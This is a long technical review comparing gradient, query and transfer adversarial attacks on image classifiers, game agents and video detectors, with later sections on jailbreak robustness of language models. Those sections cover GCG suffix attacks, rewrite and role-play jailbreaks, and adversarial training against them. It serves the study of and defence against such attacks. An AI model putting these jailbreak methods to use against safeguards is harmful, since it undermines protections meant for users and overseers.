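Average query counts are a poor substitute for the curve, because researchers usually average over successful attacks only. In Ilyas and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ tests, an attack that reused earlier gradients failed on 11.6% of the pictures, compared with 22.2% for the plain random-direction attack. Its extra successes were on difficult pictures, which raised its average to 1,781 queries, slightly above the plain attack's 1,735. On the pictures where the plain attack succeeded, the attack that reused gradients averaged only 1,214.

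Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that stretches with the query limit. After 3,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 picture, a run with a limit of 10,000 is changing single pixels, while a run with a limit of 20,000 is still changing 2 × 2 squares. The accuracy halfway along the longer run's curve is therefore not what a tester would have measured with the shorter limit.

Even a flat curve may only mean that one search is stuck. If each run has a 2% chance of fooling the model on a given picture, a single run will probably fail, but 50 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success. On adversarially trained MNIST networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also uses a million queries in total on one of these networks, but divides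 them into five runs with limits between 10,000 and 400,000. Fifty short searches and a few long ones can miss different errors.

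## How much accuracy do gradient and query attacks leave on the same model?

A query attack has less information than a gradient attack, so it should usually leave higher accuracy on the same model. On ordinary adversarially trained photograph classifiers, a query attack with a few thousand queries mostly leaves accuracy 5 to 20 percentage points higher. On some other networks it leaves lower accuracy, so the gradient attack must have missed errors that the query attack found. A fair comparison uses the same network, images, norm and perturbation budget for both attacks.

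### Recent tests on ImageNet

Djilani and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks with AutoAttack and many black-box attacks, all at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They report each attack's success rate, the percentage of images for which it changes the network's answer. The table covers two ResNets that had standard adversarial training, and Swin-L, a large transformer whose developers added pretraining and heavy data augmentation.

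| Attack | What it uses | Queries per picture | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Mostly gradients | – | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square | Scores | 1,000 | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 1,000 | 4.60% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | About 4,000 | 4.06% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | About 20 | 2.36% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
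| LGV | One substitute | 0 | 2.27% | 2.92% | 1.03% |

Square was the better of the two pure query attacks, but AutoAttack's success rate was higher than Square's by 30.0 points on ResNet-18, 27.8 on ResNet-50 and 17.3 on Swin-L.

These gaps probably overstate the advantage of gradients, because 1,000 queries is a low limit for Square. Croce and Hein allowed it 5,000 queries on another adversarially trained ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget. There it fooled the network on 46% as many pictures as AutoAttack did, compared with 37% in Djilani and colleagues' test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two networks differ.

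Djilani and colleagues tested whether more queries would help, but at a fixed perturbation budget they give figures only for the two hybrid attacks, TREMBA and BASES. Quadrupling the queries raised TREMBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 3.56% to 5.24%. At a budget of 16/255, doubling the queries raised the rate from 32.67% to 37.78%. The researchers call the effect of extra queries negligible, which seems wrong for a gain of five percentage points.

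Pure transfer attacks did worse than Square. LGV changed 90.11% of the predictions of an undefended ResNet-50, but no transfer attack built on an ordinary substitute reached 3% on the adversarially trained one. Against Swin-L, the best transfer attack's success rate rose from 1.22% with an ordinary substitute to 8.95% with an adversarially trained one.

BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weight of each substitute, improved even more, from 1.26% to 12.55%. That is higher than Square's 8.65%, and BASES used about a fiftieth of the queries. However, one of its new substitutes was a smaller Swin transformer from the same developers as Swin-L, and a real attacker may not have a model so closely related to the target.

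Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable proxy for robustness to black-box attacks. Their results support this for large differences between networks, but the network most robust to AutoAttack is an exception. It blends a robust model with a standard one, and AutoAttack succeeded against it 25.48% of the time, the lowest rate among the nine networks tested. Yet BASES with ordinary substitutes fooled it on 4.77% of images, almost four times the rate for Swin-L, probably because the blend's standard half resembles the attacker's substitutes.

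### AutoAttack's separate results

AutoAttack's combined score hides the differences between its four attacks, but Croce and Hein's 2020 paper lists the results of each attack separately for 49 networks. Three of the attacks use gradients and take 100 steps per run. Two of these are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with the logit-ratio (DLR) loss, which is aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack. The fourth attack, Square, is query-based and gets one run of 5,000 queries.

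The table shows accuracies for selected adversarially trained networks. The last column is the accuracy under Square minus the accuracy under the strongest gradient attack.

| Network | Budget | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 8.8 |
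| CIFAR-10, one-step training | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 90.83% | 69.62% | 69.24% | 69.46% | 80.92% | 11.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 19.1 |
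| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$, 3 | 55.3% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 46.6% | 18.3 |
| MNIST, PGD training | $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | −2.0 |

For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the gap ranges from 7.1 to 10.2 points and averages 8.6. Two networks for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, have smaller gaps of 4.6 and 5.8 points. The ImageNet gaps are about twice those on CIFAR-10. One plausible cause is that ImageNet images contain about fifty times as many values, while the query limit stays the same.

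On those ten CIFAR-10 networks, Square contributed almost nothing to AutoAttack's final score. Accuracy under the combined attacks was at most 0.24 points lower than under the best single attack. Gradient attacks also broke nearly every picture that Square broke.

### Why gradients usually find more errors

Each query gives an attacker the model's scores for one image. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient with respect to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which is far more information if the gradient leads towards errors.

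The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network shows how much this is worth. One run of APGD with cross-entropy took 100 steps and lowered accuracy by 42.4 points. Square made 5,000 queries and lowered it by 34.0 points, so it found about 80% as many errors with fifty times as many model evaluations. (A gradient step costs more than a query, but nowhere near fifty times more.)

Part of the remaining gap comes from AutoAttack's settings. Square starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and shrinks them over 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops it after 5,000 without compressing the schedule. On a 32 × 32 image, the attack is still changing 4 × 4 squares when it stops, so a longer run would probably find more errors by making smaller corrections.

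### Does the gap change with the budgets and the query limit?

The gap in accuracy between gradient and query attacks must depend on the attack budget. At a budget of zero, neither attack changes the model's clean accuracy. At a very large budget, both attacks, if they work, reduce accuracy to near zero, so any gap must appear and then shrink at budgets in between.

Croce and Hein tested one network, JEM-0, at two budgets with both kinds of attack. JEM-0 is a CIFAR-10 classifier that also learns to model the images. At 4/255, the stronger version of APGD left 42.98% accuracy and Square left 89.52%, a gap of 46.5 points. At 8/255, they left 7.19% and 73.12%, a gap of 65.9 points. JEM-0 is a poor guide to ordinary adversarial training because it has a small random component and its gaps are very large.

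Addepalli and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments are more useful for that purpose. The researchers varied the PGD training budget on CIFAR-10 and attacked every network with both Square and the gradient attack GAMA. Subtracting accuracy under GAMA from accuracy under Square gives these gaps in percentage points.

| Training budget | Attack budget 12/255 | Attack budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
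| 10/255 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| 16/255 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

Raising the attack budget from 12/255 to 16/255 hardly changes the gap, except on the network trained at 16/255, where it grows by two points. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cuts the gap by half or more.

Much of that reduction occurs because the more strongly trained network leaves fewer errors to find. At an attack budget of 16/255, GAMA lowers accuracy by 65 points on the network trained at 8/255 but by only 38 points on the one trained at 16/255. Square finds 84% as many errors as GAMA on the first network and 86% as many on the second, which is practically the same. At an attack budget of 12/255, the figure rises from 80% on the first network to 87% on the second, so stronger training may also make Square slightly more effective relative to GAMA. These results come from one architecture on one dataset and do not extend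 to smaller attack budgets.

The evidence on query limits is thinner. Croce and Hein varied Square's limit on a single unusual network. Djilani and colleagues doubled the limit for pure query attacks, but they also raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, so the two effects can't be separated. Neither paper reports results for Square with only the query limit raised on an ordinary adversarially trained photograph classifier. It is therefore unclear how much of the 8.6-point average on CIFAR-10 would remain at a limit of, say, 100,000 queries.

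### MNIST, where Square usually wins

On eight of Croce and Hein's nine MNIST networks, Square left lower accuracy than every gradient attack, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. On the ninth, both kinds of attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

One of these networks is provably robust on at least 93.32% of the test digits at a budget of 0.3. Square left 93.97% accuracy, so it overestimated the true robust accuracy by at most 0.65 points. The best gradient attack left 94.88%. All four attacks combined left 93.96%, so the best gradient attack's figure was at least 0.92 points too high.

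More effort can close or reverse such a small gap. On the PGD-trained MNIST network in the table above, five restarts lowered the accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy from 90.57% to 89.40%, compared with 88.56% under a single Square run. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries on a network trained by the same method, and accuracy fell to 88.25%. The best white-box result they knew of was 88.13%. If these are the same network, as seems likely, then using 200 times as many queries lowered the accuracy under Square by only 0.3 points, and the gradient attack still left slightly lower accuracy.

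### An $\ell_\infty$-trained network under $\ell_2$ attacks

The reversed order is much clearer when the attack uses a different norm from training. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an MNIST network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 and attacked it in the $\ell_2$ norm. They ran PGD with 1, 10 and 100 random restarts, and four query attacks with up to 10,000 queries each. The query attacks include Bandits, by Ilyas and colleagues, which reuses earlier gradient estimates, and SimBA, which changes the image along one direction at a time.

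| Attack | $\ell_2$ budget 2.0 | $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | $\ell_2$ budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 restart | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, a single PGD run gives 69.2% accuracy for a network that Square breaks on almost every digit. Even with 100 restarts, PGD overestimates accuracy by at least 33.6 points. Accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows in each PGD row, so the error can't be seen from any single row. The only sign of it is that the attack improves with more restarts, which shows that the shorter searches had not finished.

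SignHunter fails because it spreads its $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5 evenly over the 784 pixels, so each can change by only $2.5/\sqrt{784}\approx0.09$. This is well within the changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that the network was trained against. The same budget could instead turn six pixels from black to white, since $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. Those changes are far larger than any used in training, and Square's $\ell_2$ version can concentrate its perturbation in this way.

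The 2.4% doesn't contradict the network's accuracy of about 88% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 0.3, because the two budgets allow different perturbations.

### What a reversed order proves

If a gradient attack and a query attack use the same pictures, norm and budget, every picture that only the query attack breaks has an error that the gradient attack missed. When the query attack beats the gradient attack, a common rule of thumb is that the cause is gradient masking, a problem with the network's gradients, but this is less certain.

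A gradient attack sometimes leaves more accuracy than a query attack because its loss is poorly chosen. For the CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, Croce and Hein measured 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 47.99% under Square. Gradient attacks with a better objective beat Square by about seven points, with APGD on the DLR loss leaving 41.16% and FAB leaving 40.73%. A tester who ran only the first two attacks could wrongly conclude that gradients are useless on this network.

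Gradient attacks sometimes miss errors because they use too few restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested logit pairing, a defence that pushes the network's scores for different pictures closer together. On MNIST, one PGD run left 62.4% accuracy, 10,000 restarts left 4.1%, and Square left 6.1%. The gradients led to the errors from only a small fraction of starting points. Whether this counts as masking depends largely on the definition. Either way, PGD would have misled a tester with limited compute, and Square's 20,000 queries take far less compute than 10,000 PGD runs.

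The case for masking is stronger when gradient attacks still leave more accuracy than query attacks after such changes. K-winners-take-all, a defence in Croce and Hein's table, keeps only the largest values in each layer, so the scores jump as the picture changes. The best gradient attack left 32.34% accuracy, while the query attack Square left 20.44%. FAB failed to lower accuracy. With ten restarts of 10,000 queries, Square left 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

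Transfer attacks can also reveal errors that gradient attacks miss. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* reports that networks trained by reinforcement learning were hard to attack with PGD, but that perturbations built on ordinary networks transferred well to them. Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 36.27% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. Part of that gain could come from the same weak gradients that hindered PGD, although the combination also did best under transfer and query attacks.

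### Why the usual order proves little

A gradient attack can beat a query attack and still miss most of the errors, since both may be weak. Croce and Hein's results for 28 CIFAR-10 networks, attacked at the nearly equal budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, give a rough test of how often the rule detects a failure. On nine of the networks, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy more than ten points higher than AutoAttack did. Square beat APGD on seven of those nine and on none of the other 19. The rule therefore worked quite well for this particular attack, but it missed two serious failures.

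The table shows those two in its last rows, along with three that the rule caught.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | Square | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, network A | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Wang and Zhang, network B | 59.09% | 64.22% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
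| Sensible Adversarial Learning | 56.64% | 61.30% | 35.93% | 34.22% |

On Wang and Zhang's network B, accuracy is five points higher under Square than under APGD, which is the usual order. Yet accuracy under APGD is twice that under AutoAttack. A tester who took the usual order as proof of sound gradients would have overestimated robust accuracy by about 30 points.

AutoAttack results for Wang and Zhang's method do exist, and they undermine its main finding. Judging by their names, both networks were trained at 4/255, the budget that looked best against 8/255 attacks in Wang and Zhang's own sweep. Their accuracy under AutoAttack is below 30%, compared with 44.04% for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

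The choice of query attack also matters. In the $\ell_2$ tests on MNIST at a budget of 2.0, SignHunter, Bandits and SimBA all left higher accuracy than a single PGD run, and only Square exposed the failure. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the results for Bandits and SimBA, because Andriushchenko and colleagues searched over settings for both attacks but left Square at its usual one.

### Limited access and the worst case

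Accuracy under a query attack can be useful to know if the attacker has no access to the weights, but it can rank networks differently than worst-case robustness does. Wang and Zhang's networks are 11 and 14 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under Square, but 15 and 17 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

Randomness in a model's predictions can widen the gap between gradient and query attacks. Croce and Hein tested an ensemble of five networks with a random component, and modified Square to average 20 evaluations before accepting a change. Square left 78.61% accuracy, four points below the clean value, while APGD left 48.81%. To limit computation, they ran Square for only 1,000 steps, so the random component may not account for the whole gap.

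A model's accuracy under Square is only an upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker with limited access, because another method may do better with the same information. On Swin-L, BASES with robust substitutes did better with far fewer queries. An attacker may also gain access to the weights if they leak or the developer publishes them. The largest gap in Croce and Hein's results is for an ensemble of three small CIFAR-10 networks, evidently without adversarial training, at a budget of 0.02. Square left it with 88.55% accuracy, but an attacker with the weights could reduce that to 0.01% using APGD alone.

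## Does the relation hold outside image classification?

A program that plays video games takes images as input, so the attacker's budget can be defined as it is for image classifiers, but the score is no longer the percentage of correct labels. For language models, the budget has to change too, because there is no natural distance between two pieces of text.

### Game-playing agents

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, trained agents on four Atari games. At each step, the agent receives a greyscale image of the screen and takes the action with the highest predicted value. The attacker alters this image, but the game continues from its true state. The score is the total reward per game, called the return, averaged over 50 games.

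In Li and colleagues' main comparison, every agent had a training budget of 1/255. On RoadRunner, the return of their own method, CAR-DQN, fell from 49,456 under a 10-step PGD attack at 1/255 to 15,592 at 5/255. An agent trained at 5/255 with an older method, RADIAL-DQN, stayed between about 35,000 and 37,000 at every attack budget. These two agents differ in method as well as training budget, but Li and colleagues also trained agents with each method at three budgets. The table gives RoadRunner returns under PGD, with standard errors.

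| Method | Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-DQN | 1/255 | 49,398 ± 1,106 | 49,456 ± 992 | 28,588 ± 1,575 | 15,592 ± 885 |
| CAR-DQN | 3/255 | 47,348 ± 1,305 | 46,284 ± 1,114 | 43,578 ± 1,315 | 27,060 ± 1,117 |
| CAR-DQN | 5/255 | 42,545 ± 2,028 | 43,230 ± 1,468 | 37,845 ± 2,344 | 39,235 ± 1,519 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 46,224 ± 1,133 | 45,990 ± 1,112 | 42,162 ± 1,147 | 23,248 ± 499 |
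| RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 34,656 ± 1,104 | 35,094 ± 1,277 | 35,082 ± 948 | 32,770 ± 1,062 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 5/255 | 35,160 ± 1,157 | 36,158 ± 1,104 | 36,732 ± 1,076 | 34,826 ± 913 |

With CAR-DQN, the best training budget equals the attack budget in all three columns that report results under attack. As with image classifiers, the effect of a mismatch depends on its direction. At an attack budget of 3/255, the return is 34% lower after training at 1/255, and 13% lower after training at 5/255, than after training at 3/255. RADIAL-DQN fits the pattern less well. Its agent trained at 1/255 has the highest return under an attack of 3/255, because training at larger budgets made the agent much worse at the game even without an attack.

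Some returns rise with the attack budget, but these rises could all be noise. The largest, from 35,160 to 36,732 for the last agent, is about one standard error of the difference. The standard errors cover only the variation between games, and retraining an agent would add more variation.

A flat curve can also come from an agent that hardly uses its input. RADIAL-DQN has a setting that controls how far apart the values of the best action and the others must stay under attack. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the return was 3,992 both without an attack and under every attack they tried. The agent had probably learned a simple routine that hardly depended on the screen, like the classifiers that give the same answer for every picture.

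In the other games, CAR-DQN agents trained at 1/255 lost less of their return when the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 5/255. They kept their perfect score in Pong, 88% of their return in BankHeist and 83% in Freeway, compared with 32% in RoadRunner.

Robustness also depends on how the developer estimates the worst loss within the training budget. Training for those agents used a mathematical bound on that loss. When Li and colleagues trained with PGD instead, still at 1/255, the BankHeist return at an attack budget of 5/255 fell from 1,191 to 83.

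### Worst-case return and the attacker's goal

The proof that true accuracy cannot rise as the attack budget grows also applies to games. An attacker's strategy assigns an altered picture to each state of the game, and a larger budget allows every strategy that a smaller one does. The lowest expected return therefore cannot rise with the budget. But testers estimate the expected return from a limited number of games, so a small measured rise may be due to chance rather than a failed attack.

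The PGD attack in the table also has the wrong goal. It is designed to make the agent's preferred action less likely, one frame at a time, but changing an action doesn't always lower the score. Li and colleagues compared PGD with MinBest, another attack with the same goal, in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. At an attack strength of 5/255, a RADIAL-DQN agent scored 21.0 under PGD and 4.9 under MinBest. A CAR-DQN agent trained with PGD did worse under PGD, scoring −21.0, than under MinBest, where it scored −0.8.

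An attacker that learns to minimise the return can do far more damage than one that only tries to change the agent's actions. Li and colleagues tested both on simulated robots. An adversarially trained four-legged robot had a return of 5,367 without an attack, 5,114 under an attack that changes its actions as much as possible, and 2,355 under a learned attacker with the same budget. The Atari tests did not include a learned attacker, so the RoadRunner returns are probably well above the worst case.

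### Video anomaly detection

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find unusual events in surveillance videos. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random abnormal frame higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. They trained on street videos from Shanghai at five budgets and always attacked at 0.5/255.

| Training budget | All test videos, clean | All test videos, attacked | Abnormal videos, clean | Abnormal videos, attacked |
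|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.3/255 | 96.2% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 60.6% |
| 0.5/255 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| 1/255 | 68.1% | 26.1% | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| 2/255 | 63.4% | 23.9% | 65.3% | 12.9% |

Matched training gives the best result under attack, but here training too strongly is much worse than training a little too weakly. A network that had become robust at 1/255 would also resist attacks at 0.5/255, so the drop to 26.1% shows that training failed. The network still responds to the attack strongly enough for the attacker to reverse much of its ranking, whereas a network that ignored its input would score about 50%.

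Nafez and colleagues attribute this to the size of the input. Their network processes 16 frames at a time, or about 2.4 million colour values, nearly 800 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Small changes add up over more values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, so a budget of 1/255 can be large for video even though it is small for CIFAR-10.

This kind of network can be trained at a budget of 2/255, however. In another experiment, Nafez and colleagues raised the training budget gradually from 0.1/255 to 2/255, and the AUROC on the Shanghai videos was 88.1% clean and 86.5% under attack. Training at a fixed 0.5/255 gave 89.5% and 87.1%. The comparison with the networks in the table isn't exact, because those learned from true labels and these two learned partly from automatically generated ones. It still suggests that the problem at 2/255 was the optimisation. Nafez and colleagues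 saw no real benefit from the gradual increase, but they evidently tested it at the smaller budget, where a benefit was least likely.

Many video detectors score a whole video by its highest-scoring frame. A gradient attack on that score can fail because it gets a gradient for only one frame at a time, a problem that doesn't arise with single images. At an attack strength of 2/255, such an attack left an undefended detector with an AUROC of 48.6% on the abnormal videos of one dataset, while an attack on every frame's score left it with 0.6%. Adversarial training that used the first kind of attack would have the same weakness.

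### What replaces pixel distance in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Replacing one token with another has no obvious size. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out that if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, every replacement has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt2$, regardless of how it changes the meaning. In that representation, an attacker's budget is measured by the number of tokens.

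Researchers therefore often limit the length of a suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker adds after the original text. They can also limit changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts the tokens, or limit the attacker's computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). These budgets differ in whether they have two properties of pixel budgets.

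| Budget | Does a larger budget allow everything a smaller one does? | Does the same number mean the same thing for two models? |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix of exactly $M$ tokens | No | Roughly, though models split text differently |
| Suffix of at most $M$ tokens | Yes | Roughly, though models split text differently |
| Embedding change of at most $\rho$ | Yes | No |
| Computation | Yes, if the attacker keeps earlier successes | The unit is the same, but each step costs more on a larger model |

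The first row matters most for reading a robustness curve. Adding five tokens to a successful five-token suffix may undo its effect. If tests use exact lengths, the true success rate could therefore fall as the suffix grows, and a fall would not prove that the attack had failed. It would prove this if a prompt were counted as broken whenever any suffix up to the given length works.

A larger embedding budget allows every change that a smaller one does, but the scale of these budgets is arbitrary. A developer could multiply every embedding by 10 and compensate in the next layer. The model would respond to text as before, but an attacker limited to the same radius would have only a tenth of the influence. Most altered embeddings also match no token, so an attacker who can only send text cannot use them. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning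 Theory* (2026) treats changes to embeddings and changes to the input points as separate attacks, and defines robustness by the second. When training uses one attack and testing uses the other, asking whether their budgets are equal makes little sense.

### Training on short suffixes

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but finding them during training takes more time and memory. Fu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length $M$ by training on suffixes whose length grows only as $\sqrt M$.

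Their proof concerns a simplified model, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem, each an input with its answer, followed by a new input for the model to solve. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and can shift each one's input by a limited $\ell_2$ distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the test uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the upper bound on the expected squared error is, up to a constant factor on each term,

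$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each input. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. If the test suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps this term the same.

The proof assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the rest of the prompt, that the shift allowed for each example grows as $\sqrt d$, and that training starts from particular weights and runs forever. It also replaces the adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound.

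The square-root rule stops the bound from growing, but it doesn't make short training as good as long training. If $N=100$ and $M_{\text{test}}=100$, then ignoring constants, the last term is 1 for training at the full length of 100 and 10,000 for training at length 10. Since this is only an upper bound, the real difference could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests followed by adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They generated these suffixes with GCG, a gradient-guided search. They then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens and measured how often it complied. For GCG attacks, the success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models, where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the suffix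 lengths in training and in the attack. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes, and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

So a mismatch in suffix length seems much less harmful than one in pixel budget, where doubling the attack budget was enough to ruin Durgule's network. But the two scales aren't comparable, and making the suffix six times longer may make the attacker only modestly stronger. If the search runs for the same number of steps at every length, it also covers a smaller share of the possible suffixes when they are long, so the measured success rate may fall further below the true one.

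The correlations also don't show that the relation depends on the square root in particular. Success rises with the test length and falls with the training length, so it would correlate with many other ratios of the two. The relation was less consistent for other suffix attacks. Two of them hardly ever succeeded after training, so there was too little variation in success to measure a correlation. Two more showed a clear correlation for some models but none for the rest.

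### Computation as the budget

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the average computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Against Qwen2.5 models, GCG needed 20.0 trillion FLOPs at 0.5 billion parameters and 399.7 trillion at 7 billion, a 20-fold increase. Much of that increase is the extra computation needed to run a model 14 times as large. For an attack based on fixed templates, the increase was only 2.8-fold.

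The ranking of two models can depend on the attack here too. Extra safety training for a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, but raised it from 36% to 67% for GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed only ten steps, so these figures are weak evidence about attackers who run many more. Their curves also can't fall as computation grows, because they count a request as broken once any step has succeeded. This hides when an attack has stopped working, as does carrying successful image perturbations forward.

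More computation improves the attacker's search without enlarging the set of allowed texts, so it corresponds to the number of PGD steps or queries in the image tests, not to $\epsilon$. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied the computation used for both the attack and adversarial training. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, and kept the GCG suffix at ten tokens. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on a mix of pooled and clean examples.

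On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Success still rose smoothly when the attacker spent more. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. For the spam task, the relation is roughly

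$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{train}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1,$$

for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The costs also arise differently, since the developer pays for training once and the attacker pays again for each new text.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. Before adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation in total. The balance also shifted toward the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more computation than defence if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation, because the attacker had the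 advantage at every size they tested.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used the same data to estimate how much adversarial training brings GCG's success rate below 10%. On the spam task, the number of training examples needed falls as $N^{-0.42}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: −0.52 to −0.31). The total computation for adversarial training still rises, as about $N^{0.60}$, because each example takes more computation in a larger model. A model ten times as large would need about 38% as many examples and four times the computation. Since pretraining that model on the same text takes about ten times the computation, adversarial training becomes a smaller share of the total.

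The defender can also use extra computation when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take both images and text and had received different amounts of adversarial training. The extra computation helped the more robust models resist attacks on the image, but it helped the less robust ones only when the attack budget was smaller.

### Attacks of a different kind from training

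Just as an image network trained against one norm could fail badly against another, a language model trained against adversarial text in one position can fail when the text appears in another. Howe and colleagues trained models against adversarial suffixes and then tested them with the adversarial tokens elsewhere. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted them. Suffix length and computation don't capture this difference, because both can stay the same between training and testing while the position changes.

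Fu and colleagues found something similar with attacks that don't use a suffix. In one attack, another model rewrites the request. Training Vicuna-7B on 5-token adversarial suffixes lowered this attack's success rate from 84% to 53%. The rate was 42% with 20-token training suffixes and 55% with 50-token ones. These later differences could be chance, because there were only 100 test requests, so longer training suffixes gave no clear benefit. Against a role-play attack, the success rate fell from 76% to 39% with 5-token training suffixes and to zero with 20-token ones.

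Training with a weak search also fails for language models in much the same way as for images. Howe and colleagues trained some classifiers on suffixes of random tokens. GCG's success rate on the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the large models improved less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that no model reached the 10% target after this training. Similarly, training on random noise had done little to make Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier more robust.

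## How should defences be compared when their robustness curves cross?

If one model's robustness curve for a given norm lies above another's at every attack budget, that model is more robust in that norm. If the curves cross, each model is more robust at some budgets, so which model scores higher in a test at a single budget depends on the budget chosen.

### An example with two networks

Suppose a developer trains network A at a budget of 4/255 and network B at 8/255. The table gives the smallest perturbation that fools each network on each of five test pictures, in units of 1/255.

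| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 7.2 |
| Larger of the two | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 8.8 |

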